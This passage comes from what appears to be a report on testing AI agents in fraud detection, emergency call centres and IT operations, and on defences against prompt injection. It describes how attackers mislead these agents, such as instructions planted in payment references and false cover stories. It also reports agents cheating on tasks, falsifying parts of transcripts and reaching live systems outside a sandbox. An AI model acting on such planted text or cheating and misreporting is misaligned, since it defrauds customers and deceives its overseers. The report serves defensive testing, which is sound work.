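The agent passes if it stops, explains the problem and asks for help. It fails if it invents an answer, uses access nobody gave it or weakens a control in its way. The tester should repeat each task under Irregular's conditions, such as an urgent deadline or a second agent that keeps demanding results. OpenAI is now training its models similarly, rewarding them for recognizing broken tasks and for stopping safely or asking for clarification.

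These tests can themselves cause harm. During ExploitGym, agents reached another company's live systems even though the test ran in a sandbox. Someone with the authority to stop the test should therefore watch it, even when the copy is isolated. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The third check is to review what the agent did as well as what it produced. The agent that copied the software library earned a high reward because its result was correct, and only a review of its actions could show that it had cheated. Reviewers with little time can start by reading what the agent did after each "access denied" message. They should also look for new accounts, changed settings and contact with systems that the task didn't require.

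The agent's chain of thought can help, since many of OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating, but it can't replace the outside records that the damage tests also rely on. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs its scorers and monitors use. An organization can check for falsified transcripts by comparing them with the outside records, which should show the same actions in the same order.

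## False clearances and false blocks in fraud detection

If a bank's fraud agent clears a fraudulent payment, the money may be gone for good. Blocking a legitimate payment may leave a customer unable to pay rent or staff. Fraudsters profit from wrongly cleared payments, and someone with a grudge could exploit a wrongful block, so a bank has to test its agent for both errors.

### From a suspicious payment to a decision

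Suppose a bakery's account sends €4,800 to a payee it has never paid before. The bank might handle the payment like this:

1. A scoring model compares the amount, time, device and destination with past payments and gives this one a score of 0.91.
2. The score is above the bank's threshold of 0.85, so the bank holds the payment and opens an alert.
3. An AI agent investigates. It reads the account's history, the payee's details, recent messages and the bank's policies, then writes up a finding.
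4. The agent or an employee releases the payment or blocks it, and the bank may also report it to the authorities.

Money-laundering alerts take a similar route, often after the money has moved. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the analyst decides whether the activity has an innocent explanation, needs continued monitoring, or should go to a deeper investigation and perhaps a report. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that helps with that last step too, by drafting suspicious activity reports.

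The scoring model is usually a statistical classifier that turns a fixed set of facts about a payment into a number. An attacker fools it by changing those facts, for example by sending a smaller amount. The agent reads text and weighs explanations, so an attacker can also fool it with a false explanation for the payment.

A payment that scores below the threshold never reaches the agent, so the bank should test the threshold and the agent together. If 10% of fraudulent payments score below the threshold and the agent wrongly clears 30% of the rest, 37% get through.

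### What a fraudster can write or shape

Much of a fraud case comes from people the bank has no reason to trust:

| Input | What an outsider controls | What it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payment reference | A short free text that travels with the money | Mainly the agent |
| Merchant name | The name a business registers under | Mainly the agent |
| Identity document | The text and images in a forged or altered file | The agent and any document checker |
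| Chat message | Everything a customer, or someone posing as one, types | Mainly the agent |
| Transaction pattern | Amounts, timing and the accounts involved | The classifier, and the agent's view of the history |

Payment references are the easiest of these to reach, because anyone who knows an account number can send a few cents. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe such an attack on the assistant in a large digital bank's app. They work for Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents. A tester sent a customer €0.02 with a prompt injection in the description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. According to Blue41, the bank's existing filters missed the injection because the text looked harmless on its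 own. The bank has since fixed the flaw.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (August 2026) describes a related attack on a different bank's chatbot, which could have let an attacker take over a customer's banking session. European payment references hold only 140 characters from a restricted set, so the testers split their text across two one-cent transfers. They also repeated some of the instructions in their own question to the chatbot, so the demonstration doesn't show that the references would have worked alone. The bank fixed the problem two days after the report.

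Both chatbots served customers and did not investigate fraud. The second bank also advertises AI agents that continuously analyze transactions. Positive Security notes that attackers could target these agents with the same kind of text, but didn't test this. No attack on a deployed fraud-investigating agent appears to be publicly documented, but this is weak evidence of safety because banks rarely publish details that could help fraudsters.

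### Clearing real fraud

Research on fraud agents has rarely tested them against attackers. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found that adversarial testing was usually absent. One of the most detailed systems, *FAA Framework* (2025), investigates suspicious card payments. It was evaluated on 500 investigations but not tested against an attacker. It also doesn't learn from the cases it handles, so it can miss new kinds of fraud that a human analyst would learn to recognize through experience.

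*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested agents against fraudsters, though the agents were handling customer service. Each agent worked for an invented bank and had 698 policy documents and 17 tools for tasks such as resetting PINs and moving money. A second AI model played the fraudster in 107 scripted attacks. The best agent, running Gemini 3.6 Flash, handled 64.5% of them safely, and the worst, running gpt-oss-120b, handled 49.5%.

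The totals for all four agents differ widely by type of attack:

| Attack | What the agent should do | Handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Keep freezes and PIN rules in place | 30 of 36 (83%) |
| Prompt injection | Treat instructions in records as data | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Payment scam | Protect a real customer whom a scammer has persuaded to pay | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Chained attack | Remember earlier warning signs in the conversation | 25 of 68 (37%) |
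| Money mule | Stop someone from moving criminals' money through their account | 5 of 36 (14%) |

The agents handled planted instructions fairly well but did badly with requests that looked like ordinary banking. Similarly, cover stories worked better than commands against SOC agents. A bank that tested only for prompt injection would therefore miss the attacks these agents handled worst.

Finding the right rule was a separate difficulty. In the main test, the agent's search returned the policy documents the case required. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

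These percentages don't measure lost money, because an agent could fail a case by stopping the payment but giving the wrong reason when it passed the case to a person. The judge could also have missed harmful actions, because it was an AI model that read only the conversation. Each agent faced each attack only once, and all four ran on cheaper or openly available models.

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relied less on the conversation and checked whether attacks led to forbidden actions in 31 simulated financial workplaces with working databases. In one case, an agent reviewing international transfers accepted a claim that a request was only a system test and split a large transfer into ten parts, a way to avoid the reporting rules for large sums.

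Across 856 attacks on each of ten models, the average success rate ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% for Qwen3-Max. The attacks came as user requests, so the rates may not apply to text hidden in a case file. Most of the models are also old now.

The test applied eight techniques to each of 107 weaknesses. For Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one technique worked on 26% of the weaknesses, about four times the model's average success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly higher average (7.4%), but at least one technique worked on a smaller share of the weaknesses (21%). A bank comparing models should ask for both figures, because a fraudster can often try several techniques.

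### Learning the threshold from approvals and refusals

Attacks on fraud classifiers are older than fraud agents. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) applied adversarial attacks, which alter an input until a model changes its decision, to fraud detection. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) studied transferable attacks on card-fraud detection, which are developed against one model and then used on another. Rewording can fool classifiers that read text. In *Talking Like a Phisher* (2025), GPT-4o rewrote transcripts of scam calls so that classifiers no longer flagged them as scams, for less than one cent each.

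A fraudster can also learn from the bank's own answers. Suppose a bank refuses payments to new payees above a secret limit somewhere between €0 and €1,024. Each attempt reveals whether the limit is higher or lower, so a fraudster who halves the range every time needs only ten attempts to find it to the nearest euro:

1,024 ÷ 2¹⁰ = 1

Real classifiers combine many facts, and a fraudster may lose the use of a stolen card when a payment is refused. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) therefore built an attacker that learns by trial and error and balances testing new kinds of payment against repeating those that worked. The attack was effective against two detection systems on three datasets and required much less knowledge of the systems than competing attacks.

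An agent can make probing harder or easier. Its decisions vary from run to run, which makes the exact limit harder to find. But if a fraudster can resubmit a refused payment, the same variation may get it approved on a later attempt. The agent may also explain its refusals. A fraudster who is told "This payee is new and the amount is over €1,000" learns in one attempt what would take many attempts to work out from unexplained refusals.

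Pai and Xian's chained attacks show how a fraudster can use a refusal within one conversation. In one kind, the caller admits that the money is someone else's payroll, then asks for an ordinary transfer between accounts with the same owner. The bank could normally approve that transfer, but not after the admission. An agent that judges only the latest request will miss the earlier admission.

To test for probing, a bank can give a tester a fixed number of attempts and compare the early success rate with the late one. It can then repeat the test with the agent giving no reasons for its refusals. The tester should also spread attempts across several accounts, because an agent that remembers one conversation may not connect it with others.

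### Blocking an innocent customer on purpose

The same openness lets an outsider make an honest customer look guilty without access to the customer's account. Someone could send a shop small payments whose references mention drugs or stolen cards, or complain to the bank that the shop is a scam. The attacker might want to hurt a competitor, take revenge or extort money.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often a stranger can get a fraud agent to block an innocent customer. A bank can test this by inventing customers with clean histories, adding only material that a stranger could supply, and counting how many the agent blocks. It should separately count those the agent reports or places on a watchlist, because a real customer may not know about these decisions and can't easily challenge them.

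*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on honest people whom AI systems flag by mistake. The researchers gave an agent running GPT-6 Astra a few clues about each of 24 real cryptocurrency incidents and asked it to trace the money. On average, the agent's searches found 84.7% of the transfers that earlier researchers had labeled as laundering, and 80.8% of the transfers in its final answers carried that label.

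This is a strong result for tracing, but about a fifth of the transfers in a typical answer had no such label. Some may have been laundering that the earlier researchers missed. Others may have involved people who had no part in the crime, so a company that froze every account in the agent's answer could harm innocent people. The thieves in these cases had tried to hide their money, but nobody had planted text to mislead an AI agent.

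Safety filters can add wrongful blocks of their own. Yang and colleagues tested three AI models that screen requests for attacks:

| Filter | Attacks it caught | Ordinary requests it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22% | 12% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged ordinary requests more often than attacks. Even the filter with the fewest false alarms flagged 13 of the 107 ordinary requests, a rate that would affect many customers at a large bank. Pai and Xian's results include no honest customers, so an agent that turns away too many people could still score well.

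### Leaking customer data or detection rules

A fraud-detection agent has access to addresses, account histories and the details of other victims. Its data may also include the bank's detection rules and whether the bank has reported a customer to the authorities. In the United States and many other countries, telling the customer about such a report is illegal. The agent could reveal any of this in a message to the customer, a request for documents or a query to an outside service.

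Models seem to protect some kinds of information better than others. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes tests in a simulated bank, where most agents refused to reveal passwords but could leak personal data they had seen during a task. A fraud agent handles such data in almost every case. In Pai and Xian's test, the agents safely handled 28 of 36 attempts to extract data. The true number may be lower, because the AI judge could have rated an agent safe even if it disclosed something before refusing.

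A more reliable check is to put invented secrets, such as a fictional customer's phone number and a made-up detection rule, in the disposable copy of the system. The tester then looks for these secrets, including rephrased versions of the rule, in everything that leaves the copy.

### What financial regulators say about AI agents

Financial regulators have begun to address AI agents, mostly in general terms. The most concrete proposal is a white paper that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published with banks and technology firms in July 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that the paper proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's planned action before the agent carries it out. Such a checkpoint could stop a fraud-detection agent from releasing a payment above its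 limit, but it would be less useful against a false story that leads the agent to release a payment within the limit.

MAS followed in October with guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. They take effect on October 7, 2027, and let firms adapt their approach to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). A bank that buys its fraud agent remains accountable for it, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) explains. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

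Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has focused on agents that act for customers. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports the FCA's warning that such agents create new risks for retail customers. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, recommends work on agents' permissions and authentication, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

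FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its annual oversight report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, has put more weight on the benefits of AI. Its *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule, would shift the focus of banks' programs towards effective outcomes. The law firm Paul Weiss explains that the rule is meant to encourage innovative work with demonstrable results, including effective use of AI. Banks would still have to choose how to measure those results.

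### How 10,000 alerts can hide an attack

Suppose a bank's agent investigates 10,000 alerts, of which 1,000 are fraud and 9,000 are legitimate payments. The agent wrongly clears 2% of the fraud, or 20 cases, and wrongly blocks 3% of the legitimate payments, or 270.

Fraudsters then add misleading text to 300 of the 1,000 fraudulent cases. The text works 30% of the time, so the agent clears 90 of them. The other 910 frauds include 210 in which the text failed and 700 that never had any. The agent still misses 2% of those, or about 18, for a total of 108:

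| Measure | Without misleading text | With misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud cleared | 20 | 108 |
| Share of all fraud cleared | 2% | 10.8% |
| Honest payments blocked | 270 | 270 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.1% | 96.2% |

The agent now clears more than five times as much fraud, but its accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point, which a manager could easily mistake for normal variation. Scoring the attacked cases separately makes the problem obvious, because the agent clears about 31% of them and only 2% of the rest.

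The financial damage could be worse, since fraudsters are likely to put more effort into larger payments. If the 300 attacked payments average €5,000 and the other 700 average €500, the expected value of cleared fraud rises almost 13-fold, from €37,000 to about €478,000.

The bank might respond by making the agent stricter. If wrongful blocks rise from 3% to 5% of honest payments, another 180 customers can't use their money. A bank that tracks only missed fraud would not record this harm. It should report how many honest customers the agent blocked, how long each block lasted and what harm it caused. It should also count blocks deliberately caused by attackers separately, because an attacker who gets ten chosen customers blocked lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

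In a test, the bank knows which cases contain misleading text because it planted the text. It doesn't know this for live cases, and it may learn of a missed fraud only when a victim complains. Money laundering often has no victim who would notice, so the bank also needs employees to reinvestigate a random sample of cleared cases. In this example, 1,000 cleared cases would contain about two frauds before the attack and about 12 after it. A sample of 100 would probably contain none before the attack and one after it, a difference too small to alert the bank.

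## False reports, overload and delay in emergency response

An emergency center can't keep a caller waiting while it checks whether the call is genuine, the way a bank can hold a suspicious payment. A wrong decision can also harm someone other than the caller, because a crew sent to a false report is unavailable for a real emergency. A center that uses an AI agent therefore has to test the agent's speed and what happens when it fails, as well as its accuracy.

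### What AI does in emergency call centers

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of U.S. 911 emergency call centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The share that depends on it every day is presumably smaller. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded favored starting with routine work, such as transcribing and translating calls and answering non-emergency lines.

Emergency call centers already use AI to answer, transcribe and translate calls. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026) reports that an AI call taker in Lake County, Indiana, has handled more than 35,000 calls within months. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reports that the county's center planned to launch one on December 4, with people still answering 911 calls. CISA (2025) reports that Nashville has transcribed calls live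 since June 2024, and that live translation and transcription help staff in New Orleans process calls 70% faster.

Agents can make serious mistakes even in routine work. An agent on a non-emergency line has to recognize a caller who should have dialed 911, and one wrong word in a transcript could send a crew to the wrong street. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies of AI in medical dispatch. In one study, the best speech recognizer made about 42 errors per 100 words. In another, a recognizer tuned on simulated French emergency calls made about 16.

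*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that software from the Danish company Corti listens to every 911 medical call in the city. Since December 2023, it has prompted dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. Dispatchers can ignore the prompts without penalty. The number of calls they sent to the nurse line rose by 32%, but it is unclear whether patients are better off. Callers on the nurse line may wait hours for an ambulance. The city wasn't tracking those waits, and the Fire Department had no figures on outcomes to share. By September, officials were considering tracking the waits, according to *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (FireRescue1, 2026).

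New Orleans lets AI answer some 911 calls. OPCD, the agency that runs the city's 911 center, describes the rules in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The AI answers only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 meters of a car crash that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is calling about that crash. If the caller says yes, the AI explains that responders already know about it. The caller can then hang up or stay on the line to give more information. Callers who give any other answer return to the queue for a human operator.

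The tool addresses backlogs like those after a rush-hour crash, when a caller reporting a heart attack may have to wait behind hundreds of calls about the crash. Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* cites the agency director's estimate that the AI saves call takers at least two hours a day. But the same article reports that an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls about the Bourbon Street terrorist attack before passing them to a person, and for about 20 seconds the center had the attack classified as a hit-and-run. The delay was short, but it happened without anyone trying to mislead the AI. The agency's rules require an earlier crash report before the AI can answer, so it isn't clear why it took those calls.

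Other uses are experimental or planned. In the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*, an official at NENA, the association of 911 professionals, said that some centers are experimenting with AI triage of 911 calls during major events such as highway crashes. Seattle's medical director, Michael Sayre, wants to extend the prompts to more serious calls. *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls* (Baldock, 2026) describes a planned system that would automatically redirect callers to the correct agency.

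Many of these tools are not AI agents. Seattle's software, for example, listens and makes suggestions, but it doesn't choose and carry out a series of actions. None of the reports on these centers describes AI that dispatches crews on its own.

### Why emergency centers can't keep attackers out

An emergency center has to answer calls from strangers, whereas a security operations center can block an address and a bank can close an account. It can't safely turn away callers who sound odd, since slurred speech may be a sign of a stroke and a silent caller may be hiding from an intruder. An attacker needs only a phone to send input to an agent that answers or transcribes these calls.

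Attackers were flooding emergency lines long before centers used AI agents. In October 2016, a malicious web link made iPhones dial 911 repeatedly, flooding centers around Phoenix, Arizona, with unintended calls. Blocking those numbers would also have kept their owners from reaching 911 in a real emergency. EMS1 reported that 9% of surveyed centers had experienced a flood of malicious calls or another cyberattack, a threat that had barely registered a year earlier. That figure doesn't separate floods of calls from other attacks. NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) describes the survey as a joint project of NENA and Carbyne, the company that supplies New Orleans's AI.

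Hoax callers exploit the center's duty to respond. In "swatting", a caller reports an invented violent crime to send armed police to a victim's home. In December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, killed an unarmed man at his front door after a caller in California claimed to have shot someone there and taken others hostage. The flood and the hoax targeted phone systems and people, not AI agents, but they show that some attackers are willing to misuse emergency lines, so a center should assume that such people will also call its agent.

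Synthetic voices could make hoaxes harder to detect. Dispatchers have good reason to trust a report more when several people call about the same event, but one person with voice-generating software could fake all of those calls. An agent that counts matching calls as confirmation would be fooled in the same way, possibly faster. A tester can check for this by giving the agent several fake calls about the same invented incident, each in a different voice, then comparing the priority it assigns with the priority it assigns after only one call.

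An agent that can answer many calls at once might help when an emergency line receives a surge of false reports. But if it accepts those reports, the overload only moves from the phone lines to the dispatchers and crews. If it is too quick to treat calls as duplicates, it may attach a new emergency to an old incident. Tests should therefore mix a few genuine calls about unrelated emergencies into the surge and measure how long each genuine call takes to reach a person.

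Disaster coordinators may also want an agent to rank reports from social media and sensors. The agent could count copies of one post as separate witness reports, and a tampered flood gauge can raise a false alarm or hide a real flood. A coordinator could require a second kind of evidence before moving scarce crews, but a real disaster may have knocked out the source of that evidence.

None of the 18 studies in Lee and colleagues' review was designed to test a system against deliberately false reports. The review excluded conference papers and covered medical dispatch, not disaster coordination, so such tests may exist elsewhere. A center still can't assume that an agent with good published accuracy will resist hoaxes.

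### How dispatchers respond to a machine's advice

Keeping a dispatcher in charge protects callers only if the dispatcher can tell good advice from bad. The best-known evidence comes from a Danish trial that predates today's AI agents, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021).

The trial ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. A machine-learning model analyzed emergency calls and estimated every second how likely it was that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician immediately.

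The researchers randomized 5,242 calls, then excluded false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started resuscitation. This left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognized 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognize an arrest, with or without the alert.

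The model detected 85.0% of the cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, while dispatchers detected 77.5%. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers didn't comply with the alerts, which is the opposite of automation bias.

The dispatchers had some reason to be skeptical, because about 82% of the alerts were false. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That may be worthwhile when ambulances are available, since early resuscitation can save a life, but it is harder to justify when other patients are waiting. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit from the alerts, because the true effect on recognition could plausibly range from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

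Lee and colleagues found only one other randomized trial published between January 2021 and August 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026). It covered 1,245 situations in two Swedish regions in which several low-priority patients needed an ambulance and there weren't enough ambulances for all of them. When dispatchers asked the software to compare the patients, it marked the one it rated most at risk, except in the control group, where it showed nothing.

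In the trial, dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the software's advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The improvement with the advice is barely statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues note that a different random seed in their method for filling in missing data could make it nonsignificant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

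The Swedish dispatchers chose the software's preferred patient 80.9% of the time when they saw its advice, compared with 54.0% when they didn't. They may have been more receptive than the Danish dispatchers because they had asked for the comparison and had already decided that every patient needed an ambulance. The Danish alerts interrupted calls and were usually wrong. A center therefore can't predict from either trial whether its own staff will trust an agent too much or too little. To find out, it has to give them both correct and incorrect advice and count how often they accept each.

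Neither trial used a large language model. In one study that did, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics about which ambulance request should come first 76.5% of the time, but the requests were invented.

### How a few false reports can double the wait

Suppose a city has ten ambulance crews and each job takes an hour on average. Nine genuine calls arrive in a typical hour, so about nine crews are busy at any time. If calls arrive at random and the length of jobs varies widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait for a crew:

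average wait = chance that all crews are busy × average job length ÷ (number of crews − average number of busy crews)

With nine genuine calls an hour, the chance that all ten crews are busy is about 67%, and the average wait is 40 minutes. Now suppose an agent also accepts one false urgent report for every 20 genuine calls, and each false report takes a crew just as long. The average number of busy crews rises from 9 to 9.45. That is only 5% more work, but it cuts the spare capacity from 1 crew to 0.55, nearly half. The wait more than doubles:

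| Genuine calls per hour | Average wait with no false reports | Average wait with 5% more work from false reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 8 | 12 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 9 | 40 minutes | 88 minutes |

The table assumes that crews take calls in the order they arrive. If urgent reports go first, false ones delay less urgent patients even more. The figures are also long-run averages, so a brief burst of hoaxes would do less damage than the table suggests. A small but steady number of false reports on a busy day could cause the full delays shown without anyone noticing an attack.

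Unintentional false alarms occupy crews in the same way. Acting on every alert in the Danish trial would have increased urgent dispatches by 2.7%. If the workload in this example rose by 2.7%, the average wait would grow from 40 minutes to 59. The trial's total workload might have risen by less, because some of those patients may have received a slower ambulance anyway. A center should therefore test its agent's false-alarm rate against its busiest shifts rather than its average ones.

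### The fallback test

When an agent is switched off, staff need to be able to take over at once, with the information they need. The Danish model missed about a quarter of all calls, more than 57,000, because of downtime. Dispatchers were handling every call themselves, so the callers still reached a person. If an agent had been answering the calls alone, the same downtime could have left thousands of people without help.

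A disaster makes this kind of failure more likely and more harmful. A storm can cut the center's power or its connection to the AI service just as calls surge. NENA's report describes a sharp rise in system outages at 911 centers even in ordinary conditions.

To run the test, a center can simulate its busiest expected hour with recorded or acted calls, then switch the agent off without warning. Testers should check that:

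- every call in progress reaches a person instead of dropping
- the person can see the caller's location, phone number and what the caller has already said
- staff can see which crews are free and which reports still need one
- staff can answer calls and send crews within the center's normal time limits

A center may pass the first three checks and still fail the last one if it has too few staff. New Orleans's center has about 40% fewer staff than it needs, and Lake County adopted its AI call taker during a critical staffing shortage. In New Orleans, the AI takes calls only when every operator is busy, so a caller it sends back to the queue may still have to wait for a person. If a center cuts jobs because an agent is saving time, the agent will be much harder to switch off.

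Testers should also try failures that are less obvious than a complete shutdown. Lee and colleagues recommend fallback procedures for interruptions, incomplete audio, uncertain predictions and disagreements between the dispatcher and the model. An agent that responds slowly or transcribes only half of a call may be more dangerous than one that stops, because staff may not realize that they need to take over. Testers should record how long staff take to notice, and the center should repeat the test as people join who have never worked without the agent.

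## Limiting damage through inputs, permissions, approval and recovery

Testing an agent will usually reveal weaknesses that nobody can remove from the underlying model. An organization can still limit the harm from these weaknesses by changing what the agent reads, how it chooses actions, what it has permission to do, who approves its actions and how easily staff can undo them. Each measure stops only some attacks, and most make the agent slower or less useful.

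### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues, whose planted errors led IT repair agents to propose harmful repairs, also built a defense called AIOpsShield. It removes outsiders' text from telemetry without judging whether the text is malicious, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it. The setup has four steps:

1. A crawler lists the places where the application accepts input, and staff add any it missed.
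2. A second program sends requests to all of them, with a unique marker string as the input.
3. AIOpsShield searches the application's logs, measurements and request traces for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field that contains it.
4. A language model writes a template for each affected type of record, which separates the fixed wording from the variable parts and gives each part a name, such as "username".

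When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield matches each record to a template and replaces the parts that outsiders can write. If an attacker has put a false diagnosis in the username field, the agent receives only a label such as "User#12". The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that 50 failed logins came from one user. Staff can read the original record.

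None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers reran them with AIOpsShield in place. To test whether AIOpsShield hurt normal performance, they also gave an agent 12 tasks with no attacker present, three times each. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. That is encouraging, but the agent failed five of the tasks every time, with and without AIOpsShield, so those tasks couldn't have shown a drop in performance.

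The method suits this kind of telemetry because software writes most of it in fixed formats, and an engineer tracing a misconfigured port rarely needs to know what a visitor typed. But it works only on fields found during setup. The crawler may miss a page, a software update may add a new error message, and some records have no regular structure for a template to match. Defenders have an advantage in finding these fields because they can read their own source code, while most attackers can't, but they should still repeat the marker search after every update. The researchers reran their original attacks and didn't design new ones to get around the templates, so the perfect result doesn't show how well AIOpsShield would resist an attacker who knew about it.

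Keeping attacker-written text away from an agent is harder in a security operations center (SOC), because that text is often the evidence. If someone puts a database attack in a URL, replacing the URL with "Address#7" hides the attack along with any message to the agent. In a phishing investigation, nearly the whole email is evidence.

One compromise is to label only the fields that investigators rarely need and have a conventional program report fixed facts about the others, such as whether an address contains database commands. The agent will then miss attacks that the program can't recognize.

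Labels also don't help when an intruder forges an ordinary-looking record. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends checking whether logs, measurements and traces are consistent, but warns that related sources can agree and still be wrong. An intruder who controls a laptop may be able to falsify everything it reports, so it is more useful to compare its reports with a record the laptop doesn't produce, such as the firewall's.

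### Filters and training that attackers can work around

Many other defenses leave the attacker's text in place and try to detect it or make the model ignore it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

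The researchers used adaptive attackers, which revise each text after seeing how the defended system responds. Some were automated, and more than 500 people also took part in a competition. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although PIGuard held up somewhat better:

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
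| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Filters out text that looks like an attack | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an attack | 71% |

Meta SecAlign had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time on the same tasks. On selected scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human attackers, as a group, succeeded every time.

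An ordinary intruder wouldn't do this well, because the attackers had ample computing power and, in the filter tests, could see the filter's confidence scores. Practicing on a different model may not help much either. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large competition in which attacks did not transfer easily between open models and leading commercial ones. Still, the test results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of security.

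*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a successor study, gave the attacker less help. An AI model revised each attack six times, using only the success rates of earlier versions. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but only 72% of the adapted ones. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it stopped about 95% of the adapted attacks.

The user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the request specified the whole task and 54% when it left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". An analyst who asks an agent to "investigate this alert and fix whatever you find" also leaves that choice to outside text. Asking for a list of machines that contacted a certain address gives an attacker less opportunity to redirect the agent.

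Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited layer of defense, since filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But filters also remove text the agent needs. In AutoDojo's tests, PIGuard and a similar filter cut the share of tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half. The loss could be worse in a SOC, where the agent has to read hostile text to do its work.

### Keeping outsiders' text from choosing actions

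Another approach is to assume that some attacks will fool the model and design the rest of the system accordingly. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that apply it to different degrees:

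| Design | How it might work in a SOC | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent turns an analyst's request into one of several fixed actions and never sees the results | The agent can't investigate anything |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of steps before it reads any evidence | An attacker can change the contents of a step, such as the text of a report |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and can answer only "phishing" or "not phishing" | An attacker can get their own email misjudged |
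| Dual model | A model without tools reads the evidence, and a model with tools handles its answers without seeing them | An attacker can make the answers wrong |
| Code then execute | The agent writes a program for the whole task before anything reads the evidence | An attacker can make the values in the program wrong |
| Context minimization | The system deletes an analyst's request, including any pasted text, once the agent has acted on it | Text that the system keeps can still influence the agent |

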